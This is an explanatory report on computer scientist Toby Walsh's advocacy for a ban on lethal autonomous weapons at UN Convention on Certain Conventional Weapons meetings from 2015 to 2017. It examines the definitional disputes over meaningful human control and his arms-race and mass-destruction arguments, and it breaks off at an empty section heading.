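# Toby Walsh at the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva

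## The Geneva talks and how Walsh came to them in 2015

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which their opponents call "killer robots", are weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. Since 2014 states have discussed whether to restrict or ban them, mainly in Geneva, under a 1980 treaty called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The states have never formally agreed on a definition of LAWS. Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney, is one of the scientists who have gone to Geneva to argue for a ban. He came to the subject through an open letter he helped draft in 2015.

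### How the convention works

The CCW deals with weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. It is a framework treaty, in which the main text holds the general rules and separate protocols restrict or prohibit particular kinds of weapon. By 2015 it had five protocols, including ones on incendiary weapons and mines, and 121 states had joined, according to Wareham (2015) in *Report on Activities*. Mary Wareham works for Human Rights Watch and coordinates the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations. The Campaign wanted a Protocol VI to the CCW that would ban autonomous weapons.

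The parties decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no state party objects. One government can therefore block a treaty or limit a mandate to what it will accept. In November 2015 Austria, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands and several other states wanted to move to more formal talks, according to *Bombing, burning, and killer robots* (2015) by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament project of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, a founding member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Russia thought this premature for what it called "virtual technology". The parties agreed to another week of informal talks. The Campaign's *More talks in 2016 but little ambition* (2015) acknowledged that no country tried to block that decision, but complained that the CCW always aims low and goes slowly.

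The parties can agree on a ban by consensus, as they did in 1995 when they adopted a protocol prohibiting blinding lasers before any army had fielded one. Campaigners rely heavily on this case to answer the complaint that nobody can sensibly ban a weapon that does not yet exist. Human Rights Watch told the April 2015 meeting, as Wareham records, that military lawyers had also called the laser ban unnecessary and unwise, as they later did the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. The comparison is limited, though, because a blinding laser is one device with one effect, whereas armies add autonomy in steps to weapons they already own. India's delegation raised this difficulty in the same debate when it asked at what point a gradually changing system becomes a new weapon.

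After a decision in 2013, the parties began the talks on autonomous weapons with three informal meetings of experts, held in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and each lasting no more than five days. The chair of such a meeting writes a report in a personal capacity, and the states do not adopt it. In December 2016 the Fifth Review Conference moved the talks to a formal stage by creating a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017. Review conferences take place about every five years and can set the mandate for new work. Despite the group's name, its members are states. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* explains that states outside the treaty, international organisations and non-governmental organisations may also attend. The GGE adopts its own reports, so its conclusions have the agreement of governments. The Campaign had pressed for this formal stage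 in 2015, partly because the UN would then translate the key documents, allowing more developing countries to take part.

### Who may speak, and how

An outsider can address the delegates in three ways. The chair may invite an expert to present in the official session. There were 30 invited experts in April 2015, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An organisation may also make a statement from the floor, as seven members of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots did that week. Finally, an organisation may hold a side event, a briefing outside the official session that delegates can choose to attend. The Campaign ran three in April 2015, each from 13:00 to 14:30, and its invitation, *Time for Swift Action* (2015), offered sandwiches.

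The same person can appear in more than one of these roles. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch presented in her personal capacity to the official session on human rights and spoke at a Campaign side event the same week. The phrase "spoke at the UN" therefore does not specify the speaker's role.

Non-governmental organisations' access is not entirely secure either. On 13 November 2015 the chair asked campaigners to leave an informal consultation after the United Kingdom objected to their presence. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reported that no other state supported the request, and the British ambassador later privately assured campaigners that it set no precedent.

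Seven organisations founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in New York on 19 October 2012, according to its *Media Briefing* (2015). Some accounts give the year as 2013 because the Campaign launched publicly that April. Human Rights Watch (2015) described it as modelled on the earlier campaigns against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. It sought a pre-emptive ban on the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, and by late 2015 it had more than 55 member organisations. Eight governments, counting the Holy See and Palestine, backed its call that October, but none of them was a leading developer of military robots.

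### The open letter of July 2015

The Campaign already had roboticists and other scientists among its members, but the AI profession had taken no common position. Russell told the April meeting that his colleagues were working on one, and that the field's reputation was at risk if it kept silent. Campaigners had helped lay the groundwork in January, when Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch took part in a debate on the weapons at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society.

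AI researchers responded on 28 July 2015 with an open letter, released at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Buenos Aires. Walsh had helped to draft it and was among the first to sign. He was a former scientific director of NICTA, Australia's research centre for information and communications technology, and a member of AAAI's executive council. UNSW described him that October as an "accidental activist". Walsh's *We should not dismiss the dangers of 'killer robots' so quickly* (2015) reported that more than 2,700 AI and robotics researchers had signed by mid-August. Newspapers focused on Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *2015* (2015) highlighted other signatories, who probably meant more to the delegates in Geneva: 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics organisations, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind,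 with 21 of his staff.

The signatories asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Meaningful human control is the principle that a person must have real control over the choice of targets and each use of force. The word "offensive" makes the demand narrower than the Campaign's, which covers any weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself. Governments had a reason to care about this distinction, since the United Kingdom, for example, had told the April meeting that it owned a few defensive systems with an automatic mode, though a person always set the limits within which they operated.

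The letter's case rests mostly on the prospect of an arms race, starting with the cost of building autonomous weapons. Unlike nuclear weapons, which need materials that few states can obtain, they need a vehicle, some sensors and a computer, all of which are getting cheaper. As an extreme example, Walsh later told reporters that anyone could make "a little killer robot" with a drone bought online, a smartphone and the right software.

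Weapons made from cheap parts can be copied quickly. If the hardware is ordinary, a weapon's abilities come mostly from its software, which costs next to nothing to copy. No state could then expect to keep its lead for long, and every rival would have both the means and a motive to follow. The signatories therefore predicted, in a passage UNSW quoted, that a global arms race is "virtually inevitable" once any major military power pushes ahead.

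The signatories expected buyers other than states to acquire autonomous weapons, which would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", after the assault rifle that armed groups all over the world carry. They named terrorists and dictators among the likely users, and expected the weapons to be used for purposes such as assassination and ethnic cleansing. Iraq's delegation had already provided some evidence for this kind of spread in April, when it said that the forces of Islamic State had acquired armed drones on the black market. Those drones were not autonomous, but the signatories predicted that autonomous weapons would reach the black market too.

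The last step in the argument, as the Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* summarises it, is that most researchers have no interest in building weapons and do not want others to tarnish their field by doing so. This explains why a scientific profession should take a public stand, but it does not help show that a ban would work.

One objection to the letter's argument is that a treaty is harder to police when the parts are cheaper and the weapons easier to copy, and the armed groups in the letter's scenarios would not sign one. Walsh was aware of the problem. *From CNN* (Conn, 2015) reports that one of the five concerns he listed in a CNN article that October was that killer robots "will be hard to regulate". Russell had suggested in Geneva that inspectors could examine a weapon's hardware or software and judge whether it allows for meaningful human control. That might work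 for weapons that a state opens to inspection, but it would do little about a copy in a militia's workshop. Still, the letter's argument may not depend on controlling every copy. The race it describes starts with a major military power, and a treaty that kept the major powers from funding the development would leave everyone else with less to copy.

Other critics rejected the letter's aim. Within days the philosopher Jai Galliott called the letter "misguided" and "reckless" and recommended that people welcome offensive autonomous weapons. Elsewhere, Walsh encountered similar views that robots would fight better than humans or could fight one another. Israel had taken a milder position in Geneva, saying that prudent use of such weapons might even promote compliance with the laws of war. The arms-race argument does not answer this objection, since a weapon can be precise and still spread. Walsh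 needed a separate argument about how well the machines would perform, which he made in New York.

### New York, 20 October 2015

Walsh's first documented appearance at the UN was at a side event of the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security. The committee was not expected to decide anything on autonomous weapons that month, but it was useful to the Campaign because governments could signal there what they would accept at the CCW's annual meeting in November.

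The day began with a press briefing at 11:00 in the Church Center, on First Avenue. The delegates' briefing was to follow at 13:15 in Conference Room A of the UN, introduced by Costa Rica's ambassador, Juan Carlos Mendoza García. The other speakers were Wareham, the Canadian law professor Ian Kerr and Richard Moyes of the British organisation Article 36. The flyer, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Addressing Concerns Over Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015), lists Walsh as "TBC" (to be confirmed). By the day of the briefing, the campaign's press release, *Time for More Serious Action on Killer Robots* (2015), announced him as the "special guest" who would brief delegates. UNSW's headline described its professor as addressing the UN. He was speaking in the UN building as the campaign's guest, and no state or UN body had called him as a witness.

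The fullest account of his remarks is a Guardian report, reposted in full by AzVision as *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots warns UN of threat* (2015). "Terminator always comes up," Walsh told reporters, and he said such machines were perhaps 50 years away. He was worried about weapons that were "only a few years, at best, away". Drones at the time were controlled remotely by a human operator, and it would take very little to replace the operator with a computer.

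Walsh told the Guardian that AI worked quite well in a factory or a laboratory, but that "our stupid AI today" could not match a human brain in the unpredictable real world, let alone in battle. He said weapons made mistakes even with people in charge. Patriot missiles had struck American and British aircraft, and leaked documents on the American drone programme had shown many killings in which nobody confirmed who had died. (The Guardian report places the Patriot strikes in the first Gulf War, but Patriots shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in 2003, during the invasion of Iraq.) Walsh said that replacing the human with a robot would lead to "even more mistakes". He added that the promise of a clean war would "seduce us into warfare", even though the machines could not in fact tell a combatant from a civilian.

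Walsh's examples show that semi-automatic weapons go wrong, but not that removing the operator makes things worse. For that claim he relied on his own judgement of AI as it was in 2015. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had warned the April meeting against judging what machines can ever do by what they can do today, and an objection to stupid AI does lose force as the AI improves. The arms-race argument would grow stronger, because better weapons would be more worth copying. Walsh gave reporters both arguments on the same day. The Guardian did not report what he told the delegates.

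### Was Walsh in Geneva in 2015?

There is no record of Walsh attending the April 2015 meeting, which took place more than three months before the open letter. He is not among the roughly 40 people on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaign Delegation List* (2015), the speakers and moderators at the Campaign's three side events, or the 30 invited experts whom Wareham names session by session. Her report puts the final delegation at 50, so the list of 27 March is probably missing some people who joined later. Walsh could conceivably have been one of them, if he neither presented nor spoke at a side event, but nothing suggests that he was.

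The annual meeting of 12 and 13 November is less well documented. The Campaign held a briefing there on the second day, for which Reaching Critical Will's *2015 CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2015) lists a room and a time but no speakers. Wareham delivered the Campaign's statement to the meeting. AJung Moon, a roboticist who had also spoken in April, delivered one for the Open Roboethics initiative, a Canadian think tank, according to Robohub's *Open Roboethics initiative delivers statement to United Nations CCW* (2015). The best evidence of who took part is the Campaign's own review of the year, which records that Moon presented to the CCW in November and that Walsh joined the Campaign in New York in October.

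The earliest Geneva list that names Walsh is the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaign Delegation* (2016), drawn up for the meeting of experts in April 2016. Accounts that date his Geneva talks from 2015 therefore lack support, and they may have placed the New York briefing in the wrong city.

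## April 2016: defining the weapons by human control

Walsh's first documented visit to the Geneva talks was for the third meeting of experts, from 11 to 15 April 2016. Wareham counted 94 states, more than in either earlier year, and 34 experts invited by the chair, Ambassador Michael Biontino of Germany. Delegates spent most of Tuesday discussing what an autonomous weapon is. Several wanted to define it by how much control a person keeps over it. Walsh spoke at a side event on the same subject.

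### Walsh's role that week

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots brought about 40 people from 12 organisations. It listed most of its academics under the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts. It listed Walsh in the campaign's own group of three, with Wareham, who headed the delegation, and the film-maker Sharron Ward.

The official programme from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists all 34 invited experts, and Walsh is not among them. Five other members of the Campaign are on the list, so membership did not rule out an invitation. The University of New South Wales did have an invited expert, Jai Galliott, the philosopher who had called the open letter reckless.

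*Transparency is Not Enough* (2016), a set of flyers for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' three side events, lists Walsh's event for Thursday 14 April, from 13:00 to 14:30, in Room XXIV of the Palais des Nations. Bonnie Docherty and Ian Kerr spoke alongside him, and Yukie Osa of the Association for Aid and Relief, Japan, moderated. They discussed how to define fully autonomous weapons in legal, ethical and technical terms, starting from the principle of meaningful human control. Docherty and Kerr were both lawyers, so Walsh presumably covered the technical side. The meeting's chair held off-the-record consultations on its recommendations during the same lunch break, so some of the diplomats negotiating the text may have missed the event.

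No text or recording of Walsh's talk is known. Wareham gives only the subject of the event, and Acheson (2016), in *Out from the shadows*, the daily bulletin of Reaching Critical Will, reported on Thursday's official sessions. This report therefore has to rely on articles Walsh signed, which show what he thought but don't record what he told the delegates. The closest in time appeared on the day he spoke, and two others date from August and October 2015.

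### A gun and a drone

Two weapons illustrate why the states found a definition so hard. One is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that warships carry to defend against incoming missiles. Once the crew switches it to automatic, it detects, tracks and fires without waiting for approval, because a supersonic missile leaves no time to ask for it. The other is a hypothetical armed drone that would circle over a town for several hours, looking for people its software classifies as fighters and attacking them.

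The United States described LAWS as weapons that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", according to *UN agrees to more talks on autonomous weapons* (Acheson, 2016). Both the gun and the drone fit that description. In the American delegation's opening statement, Meier nevertheless insisted that existing defensive systems such as Patriot and Aegis were not LAWS (*U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, 2016).

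Britain defined a fully autonomous weapon much more narrowly, as one that would understand what a commander intends and why, and would decide for itself how to achieve it. Neither weapon in the example comes close to meeting this definition. The drone needs a camera and a program that sorts people into categories, and it could kill a great many people without understanding anything. Having offered this definition, the British delegation said it was "too soon to ban something we cannot define". India complained that the definitions on offer were "self-serving", because the people proposing them wanted either to prohibit the weapons or to whitewash them.

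In *Why we should ban killer robots*, Walsh (2015) conceded that the Phalanx was a good thing and said that he and his colleagues wanted to ban only offensive systems. This distinction separates the gun from the drone, but it is harder to apply to his next example, a Samsung sentry robot in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. He classed the robot as offensive and said that it had an automatic mode and could kill an intruder four kilometres away. Most people would consider a fixed gun guarding a border defensive. But unlike the Phalanx, this one targets people, some of whom may be trying to surrender. South Korea was among at least 16 states that told the April meeting that LAWS did not yet exist.

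### What the control test settles

By April 2016 Walsh was recommending a different test, "meaningful" human control. His own government had warned that any limit on autonomy would have to be defined, put into practice and verified. In *Taking a stand against 'killer robots'*, Walsh (2016) replied that none of this was necessary, pointing out that the protocol on blinding lasers sets no limit on a laser's wavelength or wattage. He argued that states could simply require meaningful human control and rely on the consensus that would "undoubtably emerge" about what this means.

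Gro Nystuen, a Norwegian lawyer and invited expert, gave Walsh some support when she told the meeting that treaties do not exhaustively define every weapon they regulate, and that negotiators usually settle definitions at the end. But the laser comparison is weaker than he made it sound. The protocol bans lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, which it defines by a measured loss of eyesight. Its drafters could leave out the wattage because they could measure the injury, and no comparable measure exists for human control.

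Article 36 coined the full phrase, "meaningful human control over individual attacks", according to *Key elements of meaningful human control* (Moyes, 2016). The concept starts from two premises, which *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) set out for the delegates. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation, is not really in control.

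Moyes proposed on the Tuesday that states treat LAWS as weapons with elements of autonomy that operate without meaningful human control. He listed four things such control requires:

- technology that is predictable and reliable
- accurate information about the objective and the setting in which the weapon will operate
- human judgement and action in time to make a difference
- a framework for holding someone accountable

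The Phalanx can pass because its crew switch it on when they expect an attack, know roughly what else is in the air, and can switch it off, and because the gun covers a small area around the ship. The crew can foresee what kind of thing the gun will hit, even though they do not choose each missile it fires at. The officer who launches the drone has no way to foresee whom it will encounter three hours later, or what those people will be doing. The software makes that judgement, and no human considers the particular attack before it happens.

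This way of dividing the weapons has an advantage over the British definition because it does not depend on how clever the machine is. The American definition does not depend on that either, but it covers the gun as well as the drone, so the delegation had to exempt existing defensive systems separately. Defining weapons by human control also takes account of how they are used, not just how they are designed. A crew that left the Phalanx on automatic beside a civilian air route would no longer have meaningful control over it, although the gun would be the same.

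Many cases in between remain open. The drone might search for tanks in an empty desert for ten minutes, or it might ask an operator to approve each target and allow five seconds for an answer. Moyes's list identifies what to ask about (how large an area, how long, how much the operator knows) but sets no thresholds. ICRC's *Expert Meeting on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), a report on a meeting the Red Cross held in March, describes the same gap among governments, which broadly agreed on keeping "meaningful", "appropriate" or "effective" control but were less clear about what those words required.

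Accepting the principle did not commit a government to a treaty, either. The Netherlands announced in April that it did not support deploying weapons that lack meaningful human control, but could not support even a moratorium. It considered existing law sufficient. If LAWS are defined as weapons that nobody controls, any state can condemn them while claiming that its own weapons are not LAWS.

### Precision and the law of war

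The case for human control depends on people judging better than machines, or at least on their judgement being worth keeping. The United States and Israel were not sure of this. Acheson reports that on the morning of Walsh's event, the United States argued that teaming people with machines had brought "better discrimination" and more time to identify a target before firing. Israel said that LAWS might have humanitarian advantages.

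The journalist Evan Ackerman had gone further in the engineering press. Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* quotes him comparing armed robots to self-driving cars. He argued that a driver should let a car take over if it is even 5 percent safer, and thought the same might hold for a robot that can check whether a person has a weapon, is pointing it or has fired it. That August, Georgia Tech (2015) publicised a reply by a researcher who also believed such systems might harm fewer civilians than human soldiers do, and who called a ban premature.

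The law of war requires more than Ackerman's checks. The rule of distinction requires an attacker to tell combatants from civilians, and a farmer guarding animals with a rifle is still a civilian. The rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Walsh replied in October 2015 that robots could neither make that distinction nor judge proportionality, that programming them to behave ethically would take many decades, and that any computer can be hacked. He was right about hacking, but the same objection applies to drones with human pilots, whose controls also run through computers.

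To support his prediction that computers would make more mistakes, he cited the leaked documents on American drones, saying that nearly nine in ten people killed by the strikes were not the intended targets. Acheson, following Amnesty International, gives a narrower figure of 90 percent during one five-month period. The bigger problem for Walsh is that people had chosen those targets, so a supporter of autonomous weapons could quote the same documents as evidence that human control works badly.

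In its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the Center for a New American Security repeated its objection of the previous year to arguments based on current technology, and pointed to self-driving cars that can avoid pedestrians. Walsh could not easily dismiss this example. In his article that week, he predicted that autonomous cars would make road deaths plummet, because most accidents are the driver's fault. He therefore needed to explain why machines that drive better than people would not also come to fight more carefully.

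Docherty's report for the same side event was *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), from Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic (IHRC). It argues that decisions to kill call for "prudential judgment", the ability to apply broad principles and past experience to a particular situation, and that a machine could hardly acquire this however much data it processed. The argument is strongest for proportionality, because there is no common unit for weighing civilian lives against military advantage. But it is a claim about what machines can ever do, which is much harder to establish than Walsh's claim about what they could do in 2015.

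The American evidence concerned machines that help people choose targets, so it supports giving the person in control better equipment more than it supports removing that person. Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, spoke in the same session and was worried even about this arrangement. He said people were growing used to deferring to machines and might not override one even when they had time to.

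### Galliott's answer: control through design

Galliott addressed the meeting on Friday morning, the day after Walsh's event. He had once supported the Campaign but changed his mind, as he explained in *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them* (Galliott, 2015). In Geneva he accepted the test of meaningful human control and argued that autonomous weapons could pass it. According to Wareham's summary of his talk, he said people can remain in control even if they take no part in the decision to use lethal force. He also said that armed forces should use the weapons carefully and that some mechanism should hold designers and engineers accountable for what they build.

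This argument is difficult for anyone who approves of the Phalanx. Nobody decides on each burst it fires. Any human control lies in the design and testing of the gun and in the crew's decision to switch it on, which is where Galliott says control can lie. Walsh accepted that arrangement when the targets are missiles, and would have to explain why it fails when they are people.

In his published reply to Galliott in August 2015, Walsh took Galliott to be claiming that no robot can kill without human intervention, and offered the Samsung sentry robot as a counterexample. If Galliott meant only that people always design the robot and put it into service, the sentry robot does not refute him.

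A better reply rests on the words "over individual attacks". An engineer can decide in advance that a gun should shoot at anything small and fast heading for the ship, because almost everything that fits that description is a missile. No comparable description identifies the people a soldier may lawfully kill, because that depends on what they are doing at the time and who is near them, which the engineer cannot know years beforehand. Design can therefore provide the reliability on Moyes's list, but not the knowledge of the setting or the timely judgement. China's delegation pointed to another weakness when it asked how anyone could ensure responsibility for faulty systems if the programmers were to answer for them.

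### "Appropriate human involvement"

The United States objected to the phrase "meaningful human control". Meier called it subjective and hard to understand, and preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment". He said the relationship between person and machine extends through a weapon's development and use, not only the moment it engages a target, which is close to Galliott's view. The delegation later added that no single standard would fit every weapon. Acheson objected that the delegation never made clear how much judgement an attack would need. "Appropriate" is no more exact than "meaningful", and it makes it easier to argue that some weapons need very little human judgement.

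States only partly reached the consensus Walsh expected. Two years later, Human Rights Watch (2018) found that virtually all states wanted to maintain human control over the use of force, though they still used different terms for it.

In April 2016 the chair, Biontino, needed four drafts to find wording that everyone would accept. The final recommendations use the phrase "appropriate human involvement with regard to lethal force", which he presented as a rapprochement between the two camps. This wording gave the Campaign less than it wanted. Someone who presses a button on a computer's advice is involved in the attack, but Roff and Moyes would deny that this person controls it.

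Algeria, Chile, Costa Rica, Mexico and Nicaragua joined the call for a ban during the week, bringing the number of countries to 14. On the morning of Walsh's event, Chile's delegate told the Campaign to "put us on the list". The recommendations did not mention a ban. Under them, the Review Conference in December "may decide to establish" a Group of Governmental Experts, which would identify the characteristics of LAWS, work out a definition and agree on "possible recommendations on options". They left open how long the group would meet, although many states favoured about six weeks spread over two years. Russia accepted the text but called formal talks premature. According to Just Security's *The International Discussion Continues* (2016), by two of the invited experts, a Russian delegate warned that Russia might withdraw from the consensus if the group became more than a place for discussion.

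## November 2017: the case for a ban at the first formal meeting

The Review Conference of December 2016 gave the new Group of Governmental Experts ten days of meetings for 2017, but the group met for only five. According to the United Nations' *Final report* (2017), the first week was to begin on 24 April if funding was available by 1 March, and otherwise on 21 August. The April date passed without a meeting. On 30 May Ambassador Matthew Rowland of the United Kingdom, the CCW's president-designate, cancelled the August week too. Schmitt (2017) reported in *Money Woes Curtail ‘Killer Robot’ Talks* that even the November week would go ahead only if there was enough money.

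Several states were behind with their dues, but Brazil accounted for 86 percent of the arrears across four disarmament treaties and had last paid into the CCW in 2010, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Diplomatic Efforts to Address Killer Robots Falter* (2017). Such a debt can stop a meeting because the UN's financial system requires all the money in advance, as Davis and Verbruggen explain in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*. So the talks lost half their time without any government having to object to them. Brazil paid later in the year, and on the first day of the November meeting it called for a ban.

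### The founders' letter

On 21 August, the day the cancelled session would have opened, Walsh released a new open letter at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Melbourne. The 116 signatories were founders of robotics and AI companies from 26 countries, including Elon Musk, Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind and the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio. The university's press release, in Scimex's *Killer robots* (2017), called the letter the first joint stand by companies on the issue. Until then only one company, Canada's Clearpath Robotics, had formally called for a ban.

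The release described the letter as urging the UN to ban the weapons, but the signatories' own requests were less definite. As Human Rights Watch (2017) reported, they offered their engineers' technical advice, regretted the unpaid contributions and asked states to "double their efforts" in November. They ended by imploring governments to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". A government could agree to all this and still oppose a treaty. Walsh said explicitly in the release that he wanted a UN ban like the one on chemical weapons.

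The 2015 letter had come mainly from researchers, whereas these signatories ran businesses. Their support made it harder to argue that a ban would damage the AI industry. But the companies named in the release were known for products such as electric cars, factory robots and AI software, and many of the founders probably had little business to lose from a ban.

### The side event of 13 November

The group finally met from 13 to 17 November, with 86 states taking part. On the Monday, from 13:15 to 14:45, the Campaign held a briefing in Conference Room XXVII on the rationale for a ban. Its flyer appeared alongside Wareham (2017) in *The Urgent Need to Retain Human Control of Weapon Systems*, a bulletin for delegates. The flyer lists Walsh for introductory remarks, followed by speakers from Amnesty International, Article 36, the Dutch peace organisation PAX and the International Committee for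 Robot Arms Control. Human Rights Watch had invited him, according to UNSW (2017). The Campaign again listed him in its own group, this time with only Wareham.

Walsh used his remarks to present two letters that AI researchers had published a week earlier. By Wareham's count, more than 120 Australian experts had written to their prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, and more than 135 Canadian experts to theirs, Justin Trudeau. (Paul Hannon of Mines Action Canada, writing in the same bulletin as the flyer, gives more than 200 for Canada.) In the Australian letter, which Walsh organised, the experts asked Turnbull to take "a firm global stand against weaponizing AI" and so make Australia the 20th country to back a ban. The Canadians, in a letter by Ian Kerr, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and two other researchers, asked Trudeau to take the same stand and to commit Canada to working with other states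 on a new international agreement.

Neither country became the 20th to call for a ban. Brazil and Iraq joined the call on the Monday, and Uganda brought the total to 22 on the Thursday. *Confronting reality* (Acheson, 2017) reports that Australia's delegation had called a prohibition premature on the morning of Walsh's talk.

At the same briefing Stuart Russell showed *Slaughterbots*, a fictional film of nearly eight minutes that he had made with money from the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the open letters of 2015 and 2017. In the film, swarms of small drones carrying explosives pick out people by facial recognition and kill them, with no human guidance. By the end of the year people had watched the film more than two million times, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *2017* (2017).

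Russell spoke on the official technology panel that afternoon. Walsh did not sit on any of the four panels. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2017) lists all 24 panellists, six per panel, and he is not among them. He is also missing from the UN's own speaker log for the technology panel, *Group of Governmental Experts of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW* (2017), and from its logs for the military, legal and ethical, and cross-cutting panels. One unnamed person spoke for a minute on the Friday, but from the floor and not as a panellist.

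### "Weapons of mass destruction"

A few of Walsh's words survive from this appearance, unlike the one in 2016. He told the side event, "These will be weapons of mass destruction," according to AFP's *Calls mount for action on 'killer robots' after UN talks* (2017). He had given his reason in a statement UNSW published the week before: "One programmer will be able to control a whole army."

He explained this more fully in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Regulating the Third Revolution in Warfare*. Anyone who wanted to do great harm used to need an army, and had to persuade the soldiers to follow orders, then train, feed and pay them. With autonomous weapons, one programmer could control hundreds or even thousands of machines. The need for persuasion may matter most, because soldiers might refuse a ruler's order to commit a massacre, while software would carry it out unless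 someone had programmed it not to.

Autonomy reduces the number of people needed for a large attack, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an attacker buys 10,000 small armed drones at $500 each, for $5 million, and three in ten kill one person each. The expected death toll is 3,000. If every drone needs a pilot and the attacker launches them all together, the attack takes 10,000 pilots. If the drones choose their own targets, it takes 21 people, including one programmer and 20 helpers who each unpack and launch 500 drones.

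To double the death toll, the attacker with piloted drones must find another 10,000 pilots, while the attacker with autonomous drones needs another $5 million and 20 more helpers. The death toll from autonomous drones therefore depends on the number of machines and hardly at all on the number of people involved. "One programmer" is an exaggeration, because machines need transport, charging and repair, but a few dozen accomplices are much easier to recruit than an army.

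The result depends heavily on the price and the success rate. If nets, guns and locked doors cut the success rate from three in ten to three in a hundred, the same swarm would kill 300 people, and the attacker would have to spend $50 million to kill 3,000. Jamming the radio link, a common defence against piloted drones, would do less against drones that don't need one. No one had shown that a swarm anywhere near this size could work. The American military's 2016 demonstration used just over 100 micro-drones, all unarmed, according to Scientific American's *Don’t Let Robots Pull the Trigger*.

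Unlike Walsh's earlier claim that computers would make more mistakes than people, this argument does not get weaker as the technology improves. A drone that never misidentifies its target would serve a mass murderer better than one that often does. Russell made a related point on the technology panel, saying that even if autonomous weapons could comply with the law of war, that would not be enough.

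But of the weapons the Campaign wanted to ban, the argument covers only cheap machines that hunt people in large numbers. An autonomous submarine that attacks warships is expensive, and one programmer could not use it to kill a city's population. A state could accept everything Walsh said about mass destruction and still reasonably propose a treaty limited to small anti-personnel drones.

### The comparison with nuclear and chemical weapons

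Walsh's statement also said that the world had already banned all other weapons of mass destruction, among which he counted nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The UN's 1948 definition covers these and any future weapon with comparable destructive effect. A large enough swarm of drones might kill enough people to qualify, but a single drone would not. In *Killer robots*, an article for the Catalan journal IDEES, Walsh instead wrote "immense destruction", which avoids classifying the weapons.

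He also pointed out in that article that nuclear weapons have not spread very far because a bomb takes the resources of a state, skilled physicists and fissile material. Autonomous weapons need none of these. That makes them more dangerous in one respect, but it also undermines the comparison as an argument for a treaty, because inspectors can guard and count fissile material. Australia warned the November meeting that nobody would be able to trace the materials for cheap autonomous weapons.

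The nuclear ban is also a poor precedent. States adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in July 2017, but no nuclear-armed state took part in negotiating it, and it was not yet in force when Walsh spoke. The states most likely to build autonomous weapons could easily stay out of a ban on them too.

Chemical weapons are a closer comparison. They too are fairly cheap and use ingredients with peaceful purposes, and nearly every state has given them up by treaty. But gas drifts over everyone in its path, whereas a drone can in principle attack one soldier and spare the person next to him. Anthony Finn, a defence researcher at the University of South Australia, made a related legal argument in Scimex's collection of reactions to the founders' letter. He argued that a weapon is unlawful in itself if nobody can direct it at lawful targets under any circumstances, and that autonomy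 does not change this test. He also argued that autonomous weapons might reduce harm to civilians, as existing "fire-and-forget" missiles have.

Russell nevertheless told the official panel that autonomous weapons would be indiscriminate. This seems to conflict with his film, in which the drones are selective. The two are consistent only if the danger is that an attacker can choose any category of people. The panellists agreed that crude weapons of this sort were already possible, and that they could target one category of people without any understanding of the people in it. Gas cannot single out an ethnic group or the members of a political party, so the comparison with gas may even understate the problem.

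Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security argued in IEEE Spectrum that December that the film's story rested on doubtful assumptions: that governments would mass-produce such drones for mass killing, that no defence against them would work, that terrorists would be able to get them, and that terrorists could mount large coordinated attacks. The success rate in the example above shows how much depends on defences. His objections are strongest against the film's scenario of a mysterious group with thousands of drones, and weaker against a government using them on its own unprotected citizens, a possibility Russell raised on the panel.

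When reporters asked the chair of the talks, Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India, about the slow pace, he said that "the robots are not taking over the world" and warned against "emotionalising or dramatising this issue". Walsh had again played down the Terminator the week before, but in March he had written in *Beware the Killer Robots* (Walsh, 2017) that the arms race would end in something much like the Terminator films. Gill's remark does not answer Walsh's argument, because a few people with many obedient machines could do what Walsh feared without any robot taking over.

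The Campaign counted at least 369 articles about the November meetings and gave the film much of the credit. Teicher (2017), who attended for the ICT4Peace Foundation, wrote in *Nations debate autonomous weapons systems* that the film set the tone of the public debate, but that delegates inside the UN were still arguing about definitions.

### Could anyone verify a ban?

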